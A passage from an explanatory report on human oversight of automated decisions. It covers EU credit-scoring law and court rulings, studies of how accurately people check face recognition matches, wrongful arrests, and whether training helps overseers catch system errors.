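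Catching more errors at about the same override rate indicates an increase in sensitivity (d′). The result is more encouraging than that of the Joint Research Centre's experiment, in which bankers also saw reasons for the AI's grades but chose no better. The difference may be that evaluators could compare the reasons with real loan files, whereas the bankers had only six characteristics of a stranger. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* offers some support for this explanation. Evaluators at an Asian microloan company made better decisions, with less gender bias, when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations.

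### When the score is already the decision

If underwriters nearly always follow a credit agency's score, the law may treat the agency as having made the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which generally include the rights to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision.

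The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

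According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice concluded that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because the credit agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

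Züger and colleagues read the ruling to mean that a process is still automated if a person merely accepts the system's recommendation. The judgment doesn't go quite that far, because it concerned the agency's score, not a bank employee's signature. But after this ruling, a bank that uses its own scoring system to refuse people would find it hard to argue that the process isn't automated just because a clerk signs every refusal.

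Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders use scores, so a lender whose staff really do weigh other evidence might get a different answer. That lender would need to prove that they do. Written reasons for each override would be more convincing than a high override rate, and so would the regular reviews Lu recommends of how overrides affect wrongful approvals and rejections.

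### What a refused applicant can ask for

In a later case, C-203/22, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the ruling. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company responsible for such a decision must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how.

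A company that wants to withhold some of this information as a trade secret has to involve an authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

Explaining a score to the applicant can also improve the review. An underwriter may need to search a long file to discover that a debt belongs to someone else, but the applicant will know as soon as she hears that the debt lowered her score, and she can send proof.

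Under Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, a consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the credit assessment, give her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell her about these rights. If it refuses her credit, it must also tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result.

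These rights apply whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if the decision is based "solely" on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the directive by having an employee sign the refusal, however carefully the employee reviews it.

Member states were due to apply the new rules from 20 November 2026. Each state implements the directive through its own law, so the details of the procedure can differ between countries. Most of the rules do not cover credit agreements that already existed on that date. The directive also does not cover mortgages, so the woman in the mortgage case would have to rely on other laws, including the GDPR.

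In *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, Guillem Izquierdo doubts that these safeguards will do much for consumers. One reason is that Article 18 doesn't say who should carry out the review or what new evidence they must consider. A reviewer who runs the same data through the same system will get the same answer. The right to a review also helps only people who ask for one, and many applicants may assume that the first refusal was correct.

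A reviewer can't approve a loan out of sympathy either, because the directive allows lending only if the consumer is likely to meet the repayments. But she can look beyond credit history, because Article 18 prohibits lenders from relying on it alone and requires them to consider income, expenses and other financial circumstances. For the man with the severance payment, a useful review would start with the letter from his employer and the date of his first pension payment.

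The directive also expects lenders' staff to be competent, but recital 77, in the text of the Council of the European Union, lets lenders prove this at company level. Member states may set requirements for individual employees. Article 26(2) of the AI Act is stricter here because its conditions apply to the individuals who oversee a high-risk system.

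## How reliable are people at checking face matches?

Most people are bad at telling whether two photographs show the same stranger. In a realistic test, passport officers who check candidate lists as part of their job were wrong about half the time, and so were students. Specialists do much better, although they vary a lot. The police officer in the stabbing case starts with photographs, whereas an underwriter who doubts a credit score can read a payslip or phone the applicant. In many of the wrongful arrests that have reached the courts, the complaint is that officers accepted a match without looking for other evidence.

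### How a face search works

The software's template of a face is a list of numbers. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) describes four algorithms from 2015 to 2017 that reduced each face to between 320 and 4,096 numbers. Developers train such algorithms on large collections of photographs, often millions, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists even if the lighting or expression differs. The similarity score beside each candidate measures how close that candidate's list is to the one from the camera image.

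A similarity score is an algorithm's rating of how alike two faces are, not the probability that both photographs show the same person. Each algorithm has its own scale, and Phillips and colleagues had to convert the scores before combining them with people's ratings. A score of 8 out of 10 for Person A means only that the software rated his face as very similar to the attacker's.

The wrong candidates look like the attacker because the software selected them for their resemblance to him. Fifty strangers on a bus may include nobody who looks like him, but a database of a million faces may include several men whom a witness would struggle to tell apart from him. A bigger database is more likely to contain the attacker, but also more likely to contain other men who could be mistaken for him. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*,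 conclude that searching enormous databases makes the human task much harder.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, suggest that similar facial features may lead people and algorithms to confuse the same faces, which would make some of the software's mistakes hard for a person to catch. A recruiter can sometimes see a good reason to reject a ranking as soon as she opens the CV, but an officer checking a wrong match sees a photograph that resembles the person the police are looking for.

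Police also use face recognition on live street cameras. The software compares passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for and alerts officers to possible matches. An officer searching stored images can spend an hour on one candidate list, but an officer in the street has seconds before the person walks away. However, the street officer only has to compare one face with one photograph, and can stop the person and ask who they are.

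### Half the lists wrong

White and colleagues based their test on the work of the Australian Passport Office. When someone applies for a passport, the office's software searches existing passport photographs for the same face under a different name, which would suggest fraud. A passport officer then checks the possible matches it finds.

In the test, each participant saw an applicant's photograph above eight candidates that real face recognition software had picked from more than a million passport photographs. Half the lists included an older photograph of the applicant, and the rest showed only other people. Participants had to pick the applicant or answer that the applicant wasn't there. They had 18 seconds for each of 180 lists and received no feedback.

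| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review candidate lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have been right on 50% of the lists, which gives an idea of how many mistakes the passport officers made. The comparison is a little unfair to the officers, because they did find some of the applicants, and someone who always answered "not there" would never have caught a fraud.

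The time limit does not seem to be the main explanation. In an earlier experiment with 36 students and no limit on each list, accuracy was 45% for adult applicants and 39% for children. Automation bias can't explain much either, because the researchers shuffled the candidates to hide the software's ranking. The time between photographs probably made the task harder, since the two pictures of an adult were taken almost ten years apart on average. Police may have a more recent photograph of a suspect, but the image from the street camera will often be much worse than a passport photograph.

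The passport officers' length of service ranged from two months to 26 years, but those who had served longer were no more accurate. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, found the same when officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs, which showed somebody else. One likely reason experience doesn't help is that passport officers rarely learn that they have let a fraudster through.

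Passport officers may do worse at work than in the test because real matches are rare. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. The officers in the study checked about 60 lists a day, so at that rate an officer would see a fraudulent application roughly once every seven working days. The experiments on the low-prevalence effect found that people tend to miss things that seldom appear.

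The software in this study is now old. In test results that the US standards institute NIST published in 2014, leading algorithms searched 1.6 million police photographs and put the right person among the top ten candidates for 80% to 97% of the people they looked for. White and colleagues calculated that human errors would roughly halve the accuracy of the whole process. Because algorithms have improved a great deal since then while people's ability to match faces has not, the human check probably accounts for a larger share of the remaining errors today.

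### Examiners and people with a gift for faces

The seven specialist examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate than the other passport officers. When the applicant was on the list, they were just as likely to answer "not there", but much less likely to pick the wrong person. That suits police work, where identifying an innocent person is usually worse than losing a lead.

That group had only seven people, but Phillips and colleagues found a similar advantage in a larger study. They asked 184 people to rate 20 pairs of photographs from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). Everyone except the students had three months and could use image software or, if they were face professionals, their laboratory's usual tools.

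The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that someone gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen pair showing the same person than to a randomly chosen pair showing two different people. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

| Group or algorithm | Number of people | AUC (median for groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners, who do detailed comparisons that may go to court | 57 | 0.93 |
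| Facial reviewers, who do faster comparisons to produce leads | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers, who have exceptional natural ability | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm from 2017 | | 0.96 |

The students had less time and probably less motivation, which may explain some of the gap. But the fingerprint examiners also had three months and did similar forensic work, and all three groups of face specialists beat them. The differences among the three specialist groups could be due to chance.

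In two years, the algorithms improved from the level of a typical student to slightly above that of a typical examiner. The comparison is only a rough guide to how software and people perform in police work, because the researchers chose difficult pairs, including some that much older algorithms had got wrong. The photographs were also fairly sharp and taken from the front, unlike many images from street cameras.

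Job title did not reliably predict an individual's ability. Every specialist group included someone who did worse than the median student, and every group except the students included someone with a perfect score. With only 20 pairs, some of this variation must be luck. But individual scores in the passport study ranged from 20% to 85% over 180 lists, which is far too wide a range to be luck.

This strongly supports selecting people by ability. White and colleagues recommend testing staff on simulations of their own work, which costs little. At the time of their study, the Australian Passport Office had no formal selection test for reviewers or examiners. A police force could test its officers on candidate lists with known answers and assign the work to those who do best. It should then retest the chosen officers with new faces, because some of the highest scores in any first test are partly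 due to luck.

People with a natural talent for recognising faces can do as well as career specialists. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* tested seven of these "super-recognisers" on the candidate lists from the passport study. They got 76% right, compared with 69% for examiners and 46% for students, although their lead over the examiners could easily be due to chance. *Selecting police super-recognisers* also found that police super-recognisers had superior ability in tests where software had chosen the look-alikes.

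Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole seven-point confidence scale, while super-recognisers mostly gave highly confident answers. An investigator who hears "definitely him" should therefore know which kind of expert said it. In the study by Phillips and colleagues, examiners gave only about 1% of the pairs showing different people a +3, the highest rating for a match. Super-recognisers were about as good at avoiding this mistake, but more likely than examiners to be sure that two photographs of the same man showed different men.

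Even the best groups made many mistakes. Examiners got almost a third of their candidate lists wrong, and super-recognisers got a quarter of theirs wrong. A good reviewer can produce a much better lead, but it is not safe to act on that lead without other evidence.

### What happens when the reviewer sees the answer

In most of these tests, people judged the faces without knowing the software's result, which they usually know in real work. Howard and colleagues tested how much this matters by showing 12 pairs of faces to members of the public and analysing the responses of 343 of them. Some saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from either a computer or another person. Each pair had the "same" label for half of these participants and the "different" label for the other half, so the labels contained no useful information.

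| Label | Pairs of different people accepted as the same | Pairs of the same person accepted as the same | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 |

Sensitivity did not differ clearly between the three conditions. The labels mainly shifted people's criterion, so those who saw "same person" accepted a match with less similarity. At the middle of the scale, the shift was enough to change "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat certain this is the same person".

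The labels barely changed overall accuracy, because the correct ones helped about as much as the wrong ones hurt. Real software is right much more often than these labels were, so following it could improve a reviewer's average accuracy. But the improvement would come from cases where the software was already right, and the reviewer would become worse at catching its errors, which is what the police need her to do.

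Telling people to disregard the software may not solve this. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that participants in an earlier experiment followed labels from a fictitious algorithm even when told to ignore them. The newer study found that people rely on the algorithm more when they are in a hurry. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that they also rely on it more when masks hide part of the face.

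*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found that an algorithm helped people spot rare mismatches but also biased them. It notes that teams of people and algorithms have generally performed well below what they could achieve if each corrected the other's mistakes.

Phillips and colleagues got much closer to that ideal by averaging an examiner's rating with the best algorithm's score, which the examiner had not seen. The typical AUC was 1, higher than for two examiners together. This suggests that people and algorithms have different weaknesses, but that people lose some of the benefit when they see the algorithm's answer before forming their own.

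A police force could copy part of this arrangement by shuffling the candidates and hiding their scores until the officer has recorded a judgement, but the officer would still know that the software chose every face on the list.

### Are two reviewers better than one?

The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric identification, on the assumption that the second will catch some of the first one's mistakes. How many the second person catches depends on how independent they are of the first.

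Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm the same false match only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose that the second reviewer copies the first 80% of the time and otherwise judges for herself. The figure rises to about 26%, because once the first has said yes, the second will agree 86% of the time:

0.3 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.258

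The rule would then require twice the staff to remove about one in seven of the errors that a single reviewer makes.

Two reviewers working separately can still make the same mistakes, because they are looking at the same face. Suppose half the false matches are close look-alikes, which each reviewer wrongly confirms 55% of the time, and the other half are easy, with an error rate of 5%. The average error rate is still 30%. But both reviewers will wrongly confirm about 15% of the false matches, rather than the 9% expected if their errors were independent, and nearly all of these will be close look-alikes.

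Requiring two confirmations also means missing more true matches. If each reviewer confirms 90% of true matches, two independent reviewers will both confirm only 81%. The table applies these figures to 1,000 possible matches, of which 500 are true and 500 are false.

| Arrangement | False matches confirmed | True matches confirmed | Share of confirmed matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 150 | 450 | 25% |
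| Two independent reviewers | 45 | 405 | 10% |
| Two reviewers fooled by the same look-alikes | 76 | 405 | 16% |
| Second reviewer copies the first 80% of the time | 129 | 441 | 23% |

A police force that measured reviewers only by how many true matches they confirmed would prefer one who copies the system's answers to one who judges independently. The copying reviewer loses fewer leads, but she adds very little protection against false matches.

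The experiment by Howard and colleagues suggests that the assumed 80% copying rate may be too pessimistic. In their study, labels had a modest influence, which was as large when they came from another person as when they came from a computer, although more people said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's. Suppose the first reviewer works without a label and wrongly accepts 19% of different-person pairs, and the second sees when the first has answered "same person" and accepts 25% of those pairs. Both would accept 4.8% of all different-person pairs, compared with 3.6% if neither saw the other's answer. But the volunteers had no boss or colleague to contradict. A junior officer who sees that her sergeant has confirmed a match may find it much harder to disagree.

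Evidence on real pairs is limited. Howard and colleagues describe an earlier study by Dowsett and Burton in which people compared faces better in pairs than alone. However, the pairs did no better than their better member, or did worse than they would have if the two members' errors were independent.

Phillips and colleagues averaged the ratings of people who had worked alone. The median AUC of super-recognisers rose from 0.83 for one person to 0.98 for two and 1 for three. Examiners reached 1 with four people. Two facial reviewers together matched one examiner, at 0.93, but ten students together reached only 0.88, so adding people did not fully make up for lower individual skill.

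Averaging also uses more information than the legal rule does. If one examiner rates a pair +3 and the other −1, the average is +1, which reflects some doubt. Under a rule that requires both to confirm a match, the same ratings count as a no. That is safer for the man in the photograph, but it ignores that one examiner was very confident. A force could record the ratings as well as the yes or no, and send strong disagreements to a third person.

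Hiding the first officer's answer keeps the second reviewer from copying it, but the same look-alike can still fool them both. To catch that mistake, the second reviewer would need different information, such as another photograph of the suspect or proof of where he was at the time.

### Arrests without other evidence

Police guidance commonly treats a face match as a lead, which officers must support with other evidence before they arrest anyone. For example, officers can check in a few minutes whether the matched person was in prison at the time of the crime, and this doesn't require skill at comparing faces.

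More than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States in recent years have been linked to facial recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. The Florida man's lawsuit against several law enforcement agencies was one of a series in 2026 (see also ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement*, 2026).

In November, a federal court in Kentucky ruled in a lawsuit that Alain Vizcay Osorio had brought against a detective. Police in the city of Florence had arrested him in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He says the detective relied on the match alone.

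The judge refused to dismiss the case. He held that the US constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as reported in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also found that, at this stage, the detective did not have qualified immunity, which often protects American officials from being sued personally. The court has not yet decided whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

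According to the complaint, under the department's own policy a match could not establish a suspect's identity. If so, the rule was right and the detective didn't follow it. Greater skill at comparing faces might have prevented the mistake, but a call to the bank or to Osorio's employer would have too.

In a similar dispute under way in North Dakota, a Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail after a false match alleges that police had no corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Fargo police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (CaraComp, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells face recognition. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful arrests after treating candidate matches as probable cause, the legal basis for an arrest, instead of as leads (McConvey, 2026, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville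 police show how not to use facial recognition*).

We can't tell from these cases how often police get a match wrong. Nobody has a reliable count of the searches officers make, and a wrongful arrest usually becomes public only when the person can prove he was somewhere else and finds a lawyer. Someone wrongly arrested who pleads guilty to a minor offence to get out of jail never appears in the figures.

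They do show that corroboration has to be independent of the face. Suppose the officer in the stabbing case puts his candidate's photograph in a line-up and a witness picks it out. This is weak evidence because the software chose the man for looking like the attacker, so an honest witness could easily make the same mistake. A phone record placing him at the scene would be much stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on his appearance.

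British police have similar problems. In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that some investigators didn't know that the results of stored-image searches were intelligence, not evidence. Some made too few enquiries before acting on a possible match, and some searched with blurred images or images containing several faces. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the result and took inappropriate action. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's report of these findings.

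Some officers seem to have been using the system without having learned the basic fact that a match is only a lead. An hour of training could teach them this, though it could not make them better at comparing faces.

The inspectorate also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, had already acknowledged historical bias in the algorithm that police forces use to search the Police National Database in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). It complained that nobody had told it earlier, although it was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

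Human reviewers may not correct this bias. Several studies have found that people are worse at comparing faces from ethnic groups other than their own. White and colleagues found the opposite in the passport test, where people did slightly better with non-white applicants (52% correct, against 48%). They suggest this is because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software could find closer look-alikes for white applicants. If a minority is overrepresented in a police database, the same effect could make it harder to reject wrong candidates from that minority.

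### Live cameras in Britain

London's Metropolitan Police first used live face recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016, according to an ICO investigation (2019). Its use has since become routine. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras and police made 173 arrests (SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026)). In October, the force announced permanent cameras for Oxford Street from December (Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026)).

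That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people who walked past. The figures cannot be used to judge how well officers checked the alerts, because they leave out how many alerts were false and how many false alerts led to a stop.

False alerts can make up a large share of the total even if the software seldom makes mistakes. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. If the software recognises 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, it will send about 28 alerts, ten of them for people who aren't on the watchlist. An officer who stops everyone the software flags does nothing to correct these errors. If the officer instead rejects half the false alerts at a glance, five fewer people are wrongly stopped.

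People make errors in up to 20% of face comparisons even under good laboratory conditions, according to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*. In the earlier experiments it reviews, people did worse under time pressure and missed more mismatches as a long session went on. Both problems apply to an officer checking matches on a busy street at the end of a shift.

Officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge in February 2024 because the software had matched him with a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. They questioned him, asked him to prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints.

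Mistaking a man for his brother is about the hardest error for an officer to catch, and few people would catch it from the photograph. But Thompson was standing in front of the officers, so they didn't have to depend on the photograph. The case shows how a live check can shift the job of correcting the software from the officer to the misidentified person, who must prove he is someone else.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy. The High Court rejected their claim in April 2026, finding that the policy set clear enough limits on where police could use the cameras and whom they could put on a watchlist. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges considered only whether the policy was lawful, not the merits of face recognition as a policing tool, so the ruling does not establish that the technology or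 the officers are accurate.

South Wales Police told Computer Weekly that its use of facial recognition had never led to a wrongful arrest and had produced no false alerts for several years. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. A force may report no false alerts because its software is very good, its watchlist is small or its threshold for sending alerts is strict. A strict threshold would also make the force miss more of the people it is looking for.

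The regulator's audits suggest that searches of stored images deserve at least as much attention as live street cameras. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the regulator audited five forces and found that they complied with data protection law better in live use than in searches of stored images. Officers do these searches mostly out of public view, without the protests and court cases that live cameras attract. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the forces fully or partly accepted all 107 of the regulator's recommendations.

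In November 2026, the British government announced an independent watchdog and new laws on police use of facial recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). The watchdog would learn more about how well officers check matches if it required forces to record every arrest and every false match, including those an officer rejected.

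## Does training make overseers better at catching errors?

Short courses tend to leave overseers better informed, more careful or more confident, but no better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. Training has helped more when it showed people what a particular kind of error looks like, or let them practise spotting it.

Researchers have tested real training courses for people who compare faces, and one experiment tested warnings in a hiring task. Experiments on training underwriters are hard to find. Most other evidence comes from medicine and simulated control rooms, and it applies better to some parts of an overseer's job than others.

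### Four kinds of training

"Training" can mean a page of instructions or several years beside a senior colleague. The table sorts it by what it should change.

| Kind of training | What it should change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General information about AI | Knowledge | A three-hour online course |
| Warnings about automation bias | Criterion, and how much people check | A paragraph on the screen before work starts |
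| Practice on cases that include the system's failures | Sensitivity (d′) to those failures | An afternoon of past cases with known answers |
| Long apprenticeship with feedback | Sensitivity across many kinds of case | Years of work under a senior face examiner |

A warning mainly changes how readily an underwriter flags an error (the criterion). But it can indirectly improve her ability to tell errors from correct outputs (d′) if the extra caution makes her open a file and read the letter she would otherwise have missed.

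*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested ways of displaying AI advice, not training, but its results illustrate a shift in the criterion alone. The advice was correct 75% of the time. Participants overrode 44% of the wrong advice and 32% of the correct advice with one display, and 35% and 23% with another. Their d′ was between 0.3 and 0.4 with both, so with the first display they were more willing to override advice but no better at detecting errors.

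### General courses about AI

The doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken 20 hours of training, compared with the three-hour course taken by the supermarket's recruiter. Their training covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In this randomised trial, which ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

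Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores are averages across six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the errors didn't affect scores in the other three cases, they lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. Only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss may have been larger among those who read the wrong advice.

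Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have done worse without it. It does show that well-educated professionals were still easy to mislead after 20 hours of training, some of it on this problem.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* also can't show whether training helps, because all 58 doctors who completed the trial had been trained. Those who could use a chatbot scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who had only conventional resources. The paper presents this as evidence of a critical need for AI education, but the difference measures the effect of access to the chatbot. The chatbot alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so even trained doctors lost some of the accuracy available to them.

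The doctors in these trials, who worked from written cases, were in much the same position as a bank underwriter with a credit file, since both can reach their own view from the facts. But half the recommendations in the first trial's error group were wrong, and no bank would keep a scoring system with that error rate. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so the doctors may have had an easier job than an underwriter does.

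Shorter lessons on AI seem to change how people feel about it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people role-played how a language model is trained, and 133 formed a control group. The role-players rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards, at 55.2 against 51.4, a difference of almost 0.6 standard deviations. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, perhaps because both sets of materials discussed AI's limitations. The study was about persuasion and does not show whether participants became better at catching mistakes. Lower trust could simply lead them to override more of an AI's outputs, including correct ones.

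In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, Chiang and Yin (2022) studied how lessons in machine learning affect how much people rely on a model, a question closer to the overseer's problem. But their participants were members of the public, who lack an underwriter's habits and knowledge of credit files.

The effect of a tutorial can also depend on how accurately people judge their own ability. In one experiment, a tutorial led people who had overrated themselves to rely on AI more appropriately, but it could make those who had underrated themselves rely on it less appropriately. An experienced underwriter and a nervous new recruit may therefore need opposite advice, which is difficult to give in a single course for all staff.

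### Warnings in a hiring task

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested warnings in a task much like the recruiter's. Their 93 participants, nine in ten of them full-time students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. They had ten minutes per job and a dashboard that rated the applicants. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise that person's academic title.

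One group received only basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. The last group read that data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
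|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' own rating of their decisions, out of five | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning nearly doubled the number of detail pages that participants opened for the first job, an effect of 0.67 standard deviations. But those who were warned did not choose significantly better applicants for either job. The reminder of responsibility had no clear effect on any outcome, which suggests that organisations may gain little from relying on a sentence such as "you remain responsible for the final decision".

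For the second job, the only clear increase was in the time warned participants spent on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which was 32 seconds instead of 15. But the transcripts contained answers to personality questions, and people could find the dashboard's mistakes only on the pages about each applicant's background, so some of the extra attention the warning produced could not help them catch errors.

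The task was fairly easy. All three groups averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for improvement. With about 30 people in each group, the researchers could also have missed a modest benefit. Participants who opened more detail pages tended to make better choices (the correlation was 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second). That may mean checking improves choices, or that careful people both check more and choose better.

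Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight simulation study in which researchers explained automation bias to some participants and encouraged them to verify the system's output. These participants did better than a control group and better than those the researchers had only prompted to verify it. Crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

Reviews of this older research disagree about whether training helps. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". A review of medical decision aids, cited by Kupfer and colleagues, lists information and training among the remedies that work. They can both be right if training reduces the bias without eliminating it, in which case the size of the reduction may depend heavily on the training.

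### Practising on the system's failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared telling people that a system can fail with letting them see it fail. In the study, 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair.

The students first spent four hours learning to find faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid for an hour. The researchers warned everybody that the aid could fail. During practice it worked perfectly for half of the students, and for the others it failed to report two of the ten faults. The researchers gave them feedback on how well they had detected the faults.

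In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid reported the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% failed to notice the missed fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had practised on missed faults. The study was small, so these percentages represent roughly eight people and two, but the effect is still very large for an hour of practice.

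When the aid missed another fault later in the test, similar shares of the two groups failed to notice (22% and 18%). The warned students had learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from the training. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, also found that failures strongly affect how people deal with an aid afterwards. Practice of this kind therefore protects mainly against the first failure that someone meets at work. The hour of practice is worthwhile if it prevents an innocent person from being detained because of that failure.

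But practising on missed alarms did not make the students more likely to doubt the aid's diagnoses. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of them accepted it, with no real difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, people who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they checked no more than others did while the aid reported nothing wrong.

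A hiring tool that ranks applicants can put a weak one near the top or leave a good one in 140th place. A recruiter who has practised only on overrated applicants will probably read the top of the list more sceptically but still not look further down. An officer using biometric identification likewise needs practice with candidate lists that include the wrong person and with lists that omit the right one.

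Among the students who accepted the false diagnosis, 20% had called up every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe this as looking but not seeing. An audit log would show that these students had made all the necessary checks.

The simulation resembles credit scoring in that a careful person could find evidence that the machine was wrong, like the letter in the mortgage file. It is a poor guide to biased hiring, where two equally good CVs contain no such evidence. The experiment measured checking and missed faults, but not how often people rejected a correct diagnosis, so some of the improvement could have come with more false overrides.

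### Professional courses in comparing faces

Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed eleven face comparison courses that government agencies in four countries and a private biometrics company provided for their staff. All eleven taught facial anatomy, told trainees to compare faces feature by feature, and included exercises with feedback. Fewer than half mentioned that comparing strangers' faces is difficult. Two referred to research on how often people make mistakes, and only one cited any evidence for what it taught.

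Many organisations treat attendance at a face comparison course as proof of competence. Towler and colleagues evaluated four such courses by giving trainees and a comparison group face comparison tests before and after the training.

| Course | Trainees | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
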